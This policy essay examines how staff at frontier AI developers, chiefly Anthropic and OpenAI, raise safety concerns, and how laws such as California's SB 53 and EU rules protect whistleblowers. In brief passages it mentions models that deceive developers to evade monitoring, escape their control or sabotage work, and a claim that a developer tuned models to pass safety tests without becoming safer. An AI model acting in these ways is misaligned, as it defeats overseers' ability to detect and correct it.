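In August, The Next Web had proposed a simpler test: whether OpenAI would announce its next pause itself or leave someone else to discover it. The result was mixed when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, since a newspaper broke the story but OpenAI's head of safety spoke to the paper on the record. Jackson thinks private companies should not make such decisions at all, because their rivals may be less careful and each company has a financial reason to release the best model first. Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI business were all behind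 at the time, so a researcher at one of them who found the same two faults would have had to argue for a delay that put the company further behind.

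## Anthropic: dissent where leading the race is part of the safety plan

At most AI developers, a researcher who asks for a delay is asking the company to give up money or prestige for safety. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, a manager can reply that the delay would itself harm safety, because a less careful company would take the lead. Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. The New Voice of Ukraine (2026), in *AI safety concerns spark researcher-management rift over model risks*, reports that they had left over concerns that OpenAI's leaders put commercial growth above safety. In Hirschman's terms, the founders chose exit, but their company now competes with OpenAI.

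### The case for staying at the frontier

According to Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety*, several of the company's founders showed in 2019 that AI models improve predictably as developers make them larger and train them on more data. Many at the company have expected very rapid progress ever since, and the argument for joining the race starts from that expectation. If that progress will happen with or without Anthropic, staying out would do little to prevent dangerous models.

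Anthropic's current safety framework, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), says that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The developer that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

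The argument works only if Anthropic is more careful than its rivals, and each company may believe that about itself. It also leaves out that a strong model from Anthropic gives rivals a reason to hurry, as ChatGPT gave Google. Anthropic acknowledges that it faces such pressure too. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks* quotes an Anthropic paper predicting "difficult decisions about safety while under competitive and geopolitical pressures" unless the world finds a way to coordinate.

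### Two effects on voice

A company that hires people because they worry about AI should find it easier to get them to talk about danger, because they give more weight to the possible harm and their colleagues are unlikely to find the worry strange. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reports that Samuel Marks, who leads one of Anthropic's safety teams, wrote in a personal capacity that at AI developers "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

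But the same people may also worry about what a rival would do with the lead. The earlier decision rule can include this worry. If D is the harm that an engineer expects from a delay, the engineer speaks when

p × (h × H − D) > q × C

In the original example, the expected harm from the release (h × H) was 20, the warning had a 0.3 chance of working, and the expected penalty was 4. If the engineer thinks a delay would do 8 units of harm (D) by helping a careless rival, the expected gain from warning falls from 6 to 3.6, which is less than the penalty, so the engineer stays silent. If D reaches 20, the expected gain is zero. Protection from retaliation then makes no difference, because the engineer thinks even a successful warning would do no good. A survey about fear would not detect this kind of silence.

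Many warnings do not require a delay. Suggesting a better filter that colleagues can add before the launch date gives rivals no advantage, so D is zero. The argument for staying ahead should therefore mainly discourage warnings that could stop a release.

Treating a lead in the race as part of the safety plan could also add to an engineer's burden of proof. The engineer may have to show both that a model is unsafe and that waiting would not make things worse by helping competitors. Testers know their own company's model but have little way of knowing a rival's plans, so they may have to accept an executive's word about the effects of waiting.

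Candour also matters at Anthropic because the company has used its employees' opinions as safety evidence. In February 2026 it judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily do the jobs of its entry-level researchers. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, this judgement rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff, because most of the relevant tests had become too easy for the model. If one employee in ten had seen signs that the model could do the job, a random sample of 16 would have an 81% chance of including at least one of them. If half of those employees kept quiet, the chance that anyone in the sample reported such signs would fall to 56%. Anthropic acknowledged that its assessments were "more subjective than we would like" and published a separate report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work.

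### Ways to object inside the company

Anthropic's framework requires a process for staff to report suspected breaches of it, anonymously or by name. They can report to the responsible scaling officer, who oversees the framework, or to at least one executive who does not work under that officer. If the report concerns the officer, a board member must also receive it. The company must investigate promptly, record its findings and protect the person who made the report from retaliation. The board receives quarterly updates on all reports, upheld or not, and prompt notice of any upheld report that involves a material safety risk.

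These rules have broadened. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let staff anonymously notify the responsible scaling officer. In February 2026, according to Anthropic (2026), it added more channels and a way to ask informally whether something might be a violation. The informal option should help people who are unsure about a concern and might hesitate to accuse anyone.

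The framework also limits non-disparagement terms, which OpenAI once used to stop departing employees from criticising it. Anthropic commits not to impose such terms on current or former employees, or on job candidates, in a way that could discourage them from raising safety concerns publicly. Anyone offered an agreement with such a clause must remain free to raise safety concerns and to reveal that the clause exists. This commitment does not settle which confidential facts a critic may use.

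Anthropic (2026) describes three channels for raising safety concerns in its list of voluntary commitments. Staff can also comment on the company's risk reports, which it publishes every three to six months to explain how dangerous its models are and why it is going ahead.

| Employee's concern | Where it can go | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Someone may be misusing a model now | An emergency alert system | Meant for incidents rather than doubts about a future release |
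| The company could do something more safely | A general forum for concerns | The framework sets no duty to reply |
| The company may have broken its framework | A named or anonymous report | There has to be a rule to break |
| A risk report is wrong or too optimistic | Internal feedback on the report | The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer usually decide |

The feedback on risk reports looks most useful to a researcher who doubts a model but cannot point to a broken rule. Executives must pass this feedback to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic who can elect some of its directors. At NASA, by contrast, a manager summarised the engineers' doubts about Columbia for senior managers without showing them the engineers' charts. If Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on what competitors are doing,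 the board and the trust must both approve the report, so executives have to write that argument down, where staff can challenge it.

In July 2026 Anthropic stopped promising the full reports to all staff with regular clearance. It now promises unredacted copies to at least 200 employees and lightly redacted ones to the rest. It said some information was too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company. That is a reasonable security measure, but it leaves fewer people able to notice if a crucial section is wrong.

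A larger gap is that a report must concern a broken rule. The whistleblower group AIWI noted that an earlier version of the reporting policy covered only breaches of the safety framework and left other misconduct to policies that Anthropic had not published. George Galatis could cite written limits at Millstone, but many of the goals in Anthropic's framework are explicitly "not hard commitments", so missing one would not necessarily count as a breach.

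There is little public evidence of how the channels work in practice. Anthropic's description of them does not include the number of reports, and the framework commits the company to regular updates only for the board. In 2024 the company published some lapses from a review of its own compliance. It had completed one set of tests three days late, and some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It judged the risk from these lapses to be minimal. Anthropic was willing to admit these small faults, but the review does not show whether an employee reported them. At Millstone, outsiders could see how many concerns staff raised, what share investigators upheld and how many users would use the programme again. Anthropic could publish the same figures without naming anyone.

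### Sharma's letter and the new pause rules

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research, resigned on 9 February 2026 and published the letter he had sent to colleagues. In it, he warned that "the world is in peril". He also wrote that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", but did not give a specific reason for leaving, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) reported that he left partly to write poetry.

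The remark about values might refer to an ignored warning, or just to the compromises people make in any busy company. Like the hints in Noort's experiment, it expresses unease but doesn't identify a specific problem to investigate.

Two weeks later, Anthropic rewrote its framework. It had previously promised not to train or release a model without adequate safeguards, whatever other companies did. The new version commits it to delay in two situations, both involving models that could automate AI research or greatly speed it up. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. That promise lapses if it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk, it will delay until its own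 precautions are at least as good as theirs.

Neither commitment applies in a close race against a careless rival, which is when staff are likely to feel the most pressure. Anthropic clarified in April that it could still pause in other circumstances, and its framework now says it would "strongly consider" doing so. So a researcher who wants a pause in such a race has to persuade the company's leaders to use their discretion. Under the old rule, the researcher could have reminded them of a promise, as OpenAI's researchers could with GPT-6.1 Astra.

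Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, told Axios for *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grow* that all the developers "succumb to the incentives". GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* was more favourable, concluding that it was better for the company to be honest about its constraints than to make commitments it would not keep. However, GovAI worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own rules. Its main point, about commitments, also applies to raising concerns, because staff who see their company break a firm promise learn that citing its rules is futile.

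Sharma's departure and the rewrite came close together, but Sharma did not publicly connect them.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon spent three years as a researcher at OpenAI and then Anthropic. On 8 September 2026 he announced that he was leaving Anthropic after four months, writing that "neither company is acting responsibly". He thought that OpenAI's staff had not fully grasped the stakes, and that Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as responsible. That belief, which he was criticising, is the company's main argument for its strategy.

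Coxon did not claim that anyone had suppressed a concern. He told Axios in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared it would, because people under pressure to race "have to cut corners". He also described what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which could help justify pressing ahead. If he was right, staff may be overestimating D, the harm a delay would do.

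Two current employees, Marks and Evan Hubinger, publicly supported him under their own names. Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes him as adding that Anthropic "is trying its best" but does not yet have a plan for ensuring that AI systems far more capable than people are safe.

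Anthropic did not immediately respond to the Associated Press's request for comment. Huamani (2026), in *‘Gambling with our lives’*, notes that the company had recently promised to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, then published an essay calling for the whole industry to slow down. In late November The New Voice of Ukraine still described Hubinger as Anthropic's head of alignment science, so he does not seem to have lost his job for speaking out.

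This suggests that staff at Anthropic can talk publicly about extreme risks, at least when their chief executive is saying similar things. Saying that a particular Claude model should not have gone on sale would take more courage, and neither Hubinger nor Marks did so. Coxon's exit, like the earlier departures from OpenAI, may make open disagreement rarer among those who remain.

### Signing together

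On 28 July 2026, before Coxon resigned, staff from competing AI developers published a joint letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted the world to be able to slow down AI research done by AI if it needed to, but did not call for an immediate slowdown.

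SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signers of the open letter on the first day, all from companies building the most capable models. The total later reached 1,324, according to Willison. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces a rough count from the first evening, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, in which 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's AI staff. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist both signed, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter.

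Signing as a group lowers each person's risk because a company can punish one critic far more easily than several hundred. In the earlier example, a lone critic faced a 0.25 chance of a penalty with a weight of 16, for an expected penalty of 4. If 400 colleagues sign and the company would punish at most four of them, the average chance falls to 0.01 and the expected penalty to 0.16. The risk may not be equal, though, since organisers and prominent signers are easier to single out. That autumn, OpenAI dismissed Jasmine Wang, who had coined the term "pacing", for reasons that are disputed.

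Coworkers often share a worry that none of them voices, and a letter also lets them find out what their colleagues think. Staff at Google and OpenAI made a similar point in an earlier joint letter about military AI. They accused the US government of playing the companies off against each other, and wrote that this worked only "if none of us know where the others stand" (quoted in TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*).

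Anthropic employees may also find a joint letter easier to support than a pause by Anthropic alone. Even if they believe that a lone pause would help a careless rival, they can support a slowdown that covers every company, because no rival would gain from it. The signers wrote that each company was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down by itself.

Getting so many signatures required a cautious text. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could wipe out humanity, accused the signers of "softpedaling". thezvi would also have gone further, but thought a blunter letter would have lost important signers. A group letter can therefore resemble a hint, because its writers tone down the danger until everyone is willing to sign.

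Amodei's signature made it much safer for Anthropic's employees to sign the letter, but it also makes their signatures harder to interpret, because some may have signed out of conviction and others because their boss had. The letter is good evidence that worry about the pace of AI was widespread, but weaker evidence that staff would oppose their own managers.

### The Axios report of November 2026

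Four months after the letter, some researchers and other employees told a reporter they feared that executives "will choose profits over safety". The article, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), drew on more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. Many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models, and some thought they should stop training new ones. Several also thought executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

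The New Voice of Ukraine summarised the report as an accusation that managers were putting the drive to win the technology race above safety. In Mills' original wording, the employees spoke of profits rather than winning, and of what executives would do rather than what they had done. The report is therefore weaker evidence of a culture of winning than the summary suggests.

Mills's reporting is also mixed evidence about whether employees speak up. People inside the companies were debating whether to release or even train new models, so they were speaking up. But some who talk to a reporter anonymously may have given up on persuading their managers or fear the consequences of being named. Mills did not report how many sources worked at each company, or that any manager had blocked a particular warning.

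An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us". The spokesperson cited delays to an early stage of training for a recent model that allowed more time for security. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's example is useful because the company accepted delays before anyone outside could see the model, but it is not public whether an employee's objection prompted them.

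### Equity after the share listing

Anthropic went public in November 2026. Before that, Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) described OpenAI and Anthropic as trying to convince investors that they were growing fast and to convince governments that their models were not too dangerous. After the listing, Amodei promised not to yield to pressure from business or politicians, according to The New Voice of Ukraine.

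A stock market listing could make dissent easier or harder, depending largely on how much of an employee's equity has vested. Suppose a researcher has $3 million of vested shares and $2 million that will vest later. Once free to sell on the market, the researcher can turn the $3 million into cash without needing the company's goodwill. Leaving would still mean giving up the other $2 million, or $4 million if the share price doubles. A listing would therefore do most to free long-serving staff, who also tend to know most about how the company makes decisions, and could tie newer staff more closely to the company.

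Speaking out could also become more awkward among colleagues. If a public warning lowers the share price by 2%, a coworker with $5 million in shares loses $100,000 and can see the loss the same day. Even if the company doesn't punish the person who gave the warning, colleagues might well call them a troublemaker.

The clearest evidence on equity and dissent predates the listing. Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, and told Axios that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He also criticised OpenAI, in which he still had equity. His case shows that the prospect of a large payout does not keep everyone quiet, but one case is not enough to estimate how many others stayed for the payout. Axios contrasted him with researchers, particularly from Google, who resigned over safety after years of work and presumably with vested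 shares. This fits the idea that money already earned makes it easier to leave.

The listing is too recent to settle the question. Mills' report, which appeared within days of it, does not link anyone's decision to speak or stay anonymous to their shares. More resignations once staff can sell freely would prove little by themselves, since people who have just become rich leave companies for many reasons. Accounts from people who had stayed silent for years would be more informative if they described specific warnings they had given and what their managers had done about them.

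## Reporting channels and legal protection for staff of AI developers

Anthropic wrote its own rules for staff who report safety concerns and can change them, but since January 2026 California law has also imposed some. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, protects certain employees of AI developers from retaliation and requires the largest developers to run an anonymous reporting channel. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written by academics at the governor's request, advised that clear protections for whistleblowers could reveal more information than companies choose to publish.

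### What SB 53 protects

SB 53 applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. "Large" developers, which have more duties, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. According to *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research group LawAI, only OpenAI and xAI were publicly known to have passed the computing threshold by late January 2026, and only OpenAI counted as large. Others may have passed it since, or without announcing it.

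The strongest protection goes to "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These incidents include a loss of control over a model that injures someone and, in some circumstances, a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring.

A covered employee can report that the developer has broken the law's transparency rules, or that its work poses a "specific and substantial danger" to the public because of a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The model must contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading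 the control of its developer or user.

The employee needs reasonable cause to believe this but does not have to be right. They can report the concern to a superior, a covered colleague with authority to look into the problem, a federal authority or California's Attorney General.

Large developers must also let covered employees report anonymously inside the company. They must update the person who made the report every month on the investigation and any action taken. At least once a quarter, they must share the reports and their responses with their officers and directors, except those accused in a report.

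An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. They must first show that their report more likely than not contributed to the penalty. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way anyway. A judge can block the retaliation while the case continues. In deciding whether to block it, the judge must consider how the retaliation affects colleagues' willingness to speak. An employee who wins can also recover legal fees.

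### An evaluator whose test stops early

Suppose an evaluator at a large developer is testing whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon. The plan calls for ten days of tests, but after four the results look acceptable, and a manager stops the testing so that the model can go on sale on time.

The evaluator is clearly a covered employee but would struggle to report a catastrophic risk, because four days of acceptable results are hardly reasonable cause to believe that the model is dangerous. The other six days might have provided evidence that it is.

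A breach of the transparency rules is easier to show. A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it. When it releases a model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and not make materially misleading statements about them. If the framework requires ten days of tests, or the company describes the shortened tests as complete, the evaluator can report a violation. If the framework requires only "appropriate" testing, shortening the tests may not breach it.

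How much staff can report depends partly on how firmly their employer worded its promises. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) found that most of the 12 companies it studied used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions like pausing development. SB 53 lets a large developer soften its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A law that protects people who report broken promises gives companies a reason to promise less, although competition probably gives them a stronger one.

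The evaluator decides to use the anonymous channel, which requires only good faith. But few people knew that the tests had stopped early, so the manager may guess who reported it. LawAI notes that the law does not explicitly bar companies from trying to identify an anonymous reporter. If the model goes on sale in nine days, the first monthly update may also arrive after the launch, and the directors may not hear about the report for almost three months.

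If the manager then moves the evaluator to other work, SB 53's rules on proof would help the evaluator a great deal. Once an employee has shown that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, doubt about whose account is right counts against the company. Outsiders had no good basis for choosing between the two accounts in the dispute over OpenAI's dismissals of three safety researchers in October 2026. But that dispute was largely about contacts with outside researchers or evaluators, and the law's list of protected recipients does not include such outsiders, METR among them.

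LawAI also points out that someone who reports in good faith, but without reasonable cause for their belief, may use the anonymous channel and still have no claim under SB 53 if the company identifies and punishes them.

### People and hazards outside the law

If the evaluator were a contractor, SB 53 would probably not protect them. This is a serious gap because AI developers often hire contractors to attack their models in search of faults and to run safety tests. LawAI thinks a court might treat a contractor who works full-time for one company over a long period as an employee, but few people would want to rely on that before speaking up.

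Employees outside safety roles get partial protection. California's general whistleblower statute protects an engineer who prepares training data, sees an alarming result, and reports a breach of the law, including SB 53. The engineer has no such protection when reporting a catastrophic risk that breaks no law. It is unclear who counts as a covered employee under SB 53. A court might include anyone who works on information security, or only the few people who study catastrophic risks.

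The law also leaves out many hazards. LawAI observes that, read literally, the law does not protect a worker who warns of a risk of 49 deaths, whereas New York protects workers who report a serious danger to even one person. The law does not cover a cyberattack that a person directs a model to carry out, however large the attack is. It also would not cover the mental health crises among ChatGPT users, since they happened in separate conversations and the model was not doing any of the three things the law lists.

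Tracy Rosenberg of the campaign group Oakland Privacy, who had supported an early draft, told the San Francisco Public Press that legislators had "winnowed" it down to certain people and certain threats. A narrower law has some advantages. Safety staff are usually best placed to judge these risks, so their reports should be better informed, and an Attorney General's office with little AI expertise could not investigate every complaint about a chatbot. But employees have to work out whether the law covers them before they speak, and those who are unsure may say nothing.

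### Protection in Europe and a proposal in Washington

Since August 2026, the European Union's general whistleblower directive has also protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. It covers employees, contractors, and relatives who might suffer retaliation. LawAI thinks covering relatives matters in the San Francisco area, where both members of a couple often work in AI. The directive also protects some public disclosures, such as those made when the public is in imminent danger.

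The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises the most capable models, opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. People can use it to report suspected breaches and answer the office's follow-up questions anonymously.

European whistleblower rules protect reports of lawbreaking rather than of danger as such. But the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, so cutting a test short could break the law. An evaluator in San Francisco could also report to the AI Office, though European law would probably do little to stop a Californian employer from dismissing them.

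The United States has no single federal whistleblower law, and its protections for private employees mostly cover specific kinds of wrongdoing. Three Republican and three Democratic U.S. senators introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) to fill this gap. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, consider it the strongest proposal so far because it would protect reports of a "substantial and specific" danger even if nobody had broken a law. In their example, an employee foresees the Hugging Face break-in and warns the government, and it is unclear whether current law would protect that employee. Koch founded the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that campaigns for such laws.

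The bill was still in committee in June 2026, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. That month, two of its sponsors proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes.

| | SB 53 | EU AI Act and whistleblower directive | AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Employees, but only those in safety roles for dangers that break no law | Employees, contractors and some people connected to them | Employees and, in the June 2026 amendment, contractors |
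| Which concerns count | Breaches of law and catastrophic risks | Breaches of the AI Act | Breaches of law and "substantial and specific" dangers |
| Main outside recipients | Attorney General or a federal authority | AI Office or national authorities | Congress or the Justice Department |
| Remedy for retaliation | Damages, court orders and legal fees | Depends on each country's law | Reinstatement and double back pay |
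| Status | In force since January 2026 | In force since August 2026 | Not yet law in August 2026 |

Congress could also weaken California's protections for employees. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft that would override state AI laws for three years, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. Whether employees lost protection would depend on the final wording and on what federal protection replaced it.

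Several AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have lobbied against bills that would protect whistleblowers. According to The Information, they argued that the protections might expose trade secrets. SB 53 partly addresses this objection by keeping employees' reports out of public records and requiring officials to consider trade secrets before they pass a report on.

### Scores for speak-up policies

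Stelling and colleagues scored the 12 companies' safety frameworks on 65 criteria, including "speak-up culture". On that one, Anthropic and G42, an AI company based in the United Arab Emirates, each scored 90%. Microsoft and xAI scored 75%, OpenAI scored 25%, and almost all the others scored 10% or less. Anthropic earned its score with anonymous reporting, protection from retaliation and limits on non-disparagement agreements.

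These scores measure what a company has promised in one document. OpenAI lost marks because its framework did not promise protection from retaliation, although its separate Raising Concerns Policy expressly prohibits retaliation. The score for xAI is harder to reconcile with former staff's accounts. One said that people there survived by "shutting up", and an engineer is suing the company, alleging that it fired him over safety concerns. Those accounts may be wrong or unrepresentative, but if they are right, a score based on the framework could not have reflected the problem.

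A written promise still has some value, because staff can cite it and, in California, may have legal protection if they report that a large developer has broken it. The scores also show that Anthropic, Microsoft and xAI had made firmer promises about letting staff raise concerns than about having anyone independent take them up. Anthropic scored 90% for letting people speak up but only 25% for having a body that can challenge management's decisions, and Microsoft and xAI scored 10% or less for having such a body.

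The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) assesses whistleblowing as part of a broader category, governance and accountability. In July 2026, the nine companies' grades in this category ranged from B to F, and four companies got an F. The grade also depends on a company's structure, so a low one does not necessarily mean a poor whistleblowing policy.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that seven outside reviewers gave the grades, using public information and a questionnaire that five of the nine companies completed. It also notes that several reviewers are well known for warning about AI's dangers, which may have made them stricter.

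In *Whistleblowing policies* (2025), the Future of Life Institute asks companies whether staff can report pressure to compromise safety standards, and whether they can report credible concerns about conduct that breaks no specific rule. These questions are better than asking only whether a policy exists. An evaluator whose test stopped early, for example, might have either complaint. But the companies answer for themselves, and managers may sincerely describe a policy that their staff have never heard of.

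Who runs the channel also matters. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that OpenAI's whistleblower channels run through its legal team, which would also defend the company in a dispute over a report. SB 53 requires a "reasonable" internal process but does not rule out this arrangement.

### What staff have told outsiders

Some of the earliest direct evidence from staff came in March 2024, in a report that the company Gladstone AI wrote for the US State Department. Gladstone AI spoke to more than 200 experts, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says* (Perrigo, 2024) describes what some of them said in private. One person said their employer was lax about safety because it did not want to slow down its work on more powerful systems. Another expert, with direct knowledge of one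 developer's practices, thought the developer was adjusting its models to pass safety tests without making them safer.

Many staff with concerns thought that they would probably lose their influence over later decisions if they went public. This loss is hard to remedy by law, because a court can reinstate an employee but cannot make colleagues invite them to the meeting where people decide on the next release.

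The interviews are more than two years old, and the speakers and their employers are anonymous. The interviews also don't show how common these worries were, since the people who agreed to talk may have been unusually concerned.

AIWI has been running a more systematic survey. Employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta can answer anonymously and without naming their employer. AIWI says the questions cover what concerns people could raise, what stops them, how companies evaluate concerns and which channels people use. To exclude impostors, it recruits through known contacts and includes questions only an insider should be able to answer. AIWI has promised a report but does not appear to have published any results or a sample size.

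In an earlier AIWI survey, most of the insiders who answered did not know whether their company had an internal whistleblowing policy, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*. Roughly half doubted that they could tell whether something they had seen was a serious cause for concern. The lack of awareness should be easy to fix, and SB 53 now requires developers to tell covered employees about their rights. The self-doubt is harder to fix, because a person who cannot judge how serious a result is will also struggle to judge whether they have "reasonable cause" to report it.

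These percentages depend heavily on who chose to answer. Suppose 100 of a company's 1,000 employees, or 10%, have kept quiet about a safety concern. If those 100 welcome an anonymous outlet, 20% of them might answer a survey, compared with 5% of their colleagues. Then 20 of the 65 respondents, or 31%, would report having kept quiet. If the 100 are afraid to answer and only 2% of them do, the figure would be 2 of 47, or 4%.

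Recruiting through a whistleblower group could bias the survey result in either direction, since the group's name may attract people with a grievance and deter those who fear their employer. Repeating the survey every year would help if the same kinds of people kept answering, because changes between years might then be informative even if a single year's result was not. Interviewing a random sample of staff would be better still but would require the companies' cooperation.

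AIWI has also collected cases of people who raised concerns at AI and other large technology companies, 6 named and 16 anonymous. An AIWI staff member writes that in most cases, people raised the concern internally first and went outside after that failed. This fits the accounts from OpenAI and xAI, but such a collection would rarely include concerns that a manager resolved.

### Making someone act

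Laws against retaliation mostly reduce the penalty for speaking up. They do much less to raise its perceived impact, which is also part of the earlier decision rule. The evaluator could report the shortened test, suffer no harm and still see the model go on sale on the planned date. Before the Hugging Face break-in, two OpenAI employees warned executives about security and were told that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible, an answer that better legal protection would not have changed.

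LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a set of comments on California's plans, argued that how the government handles a report may be more important than protecting the person who makes it. SB 53 is weak on this point because the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has not broken a law, and the state's emergency services office, which receives companies' incident reports, has no clear power to make those companies change anything. The fine for retaliation is at most $10,000. A large developer that ignores its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of its annual revenue.

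An outside body that receives staff concerns can force a company to respond if it has enough power. The nuclear regulator did this at Millstone by keeping the reactors shut until managers dealt with their staff's concerns. The European Commission has had comparable powers over the most capable AI models since August 2026. It can demand documents, restrict a model's sale in the EU and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover.

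Such powers may help even if the regulator never uses them. A manager who knows that the evaluator can take the matter to the regulator has a reason to finish the test, or at least to explain properly why four days were enough. Staff might then also expect internal reports to achieve more.

But the authority must understand the report and act on it before the release. George Galatis took his complaint about Millstone to a regulator that had its own inspectors and written limits to check against, and the case still took years. Starting in 2027, California's Attorney General must give the Legislature anonymised figures on employees' reports every year. If the figures also showed how many reports led a company to change something, and how long that took, they would help evaluators decide whether reporting is worth the trouble.
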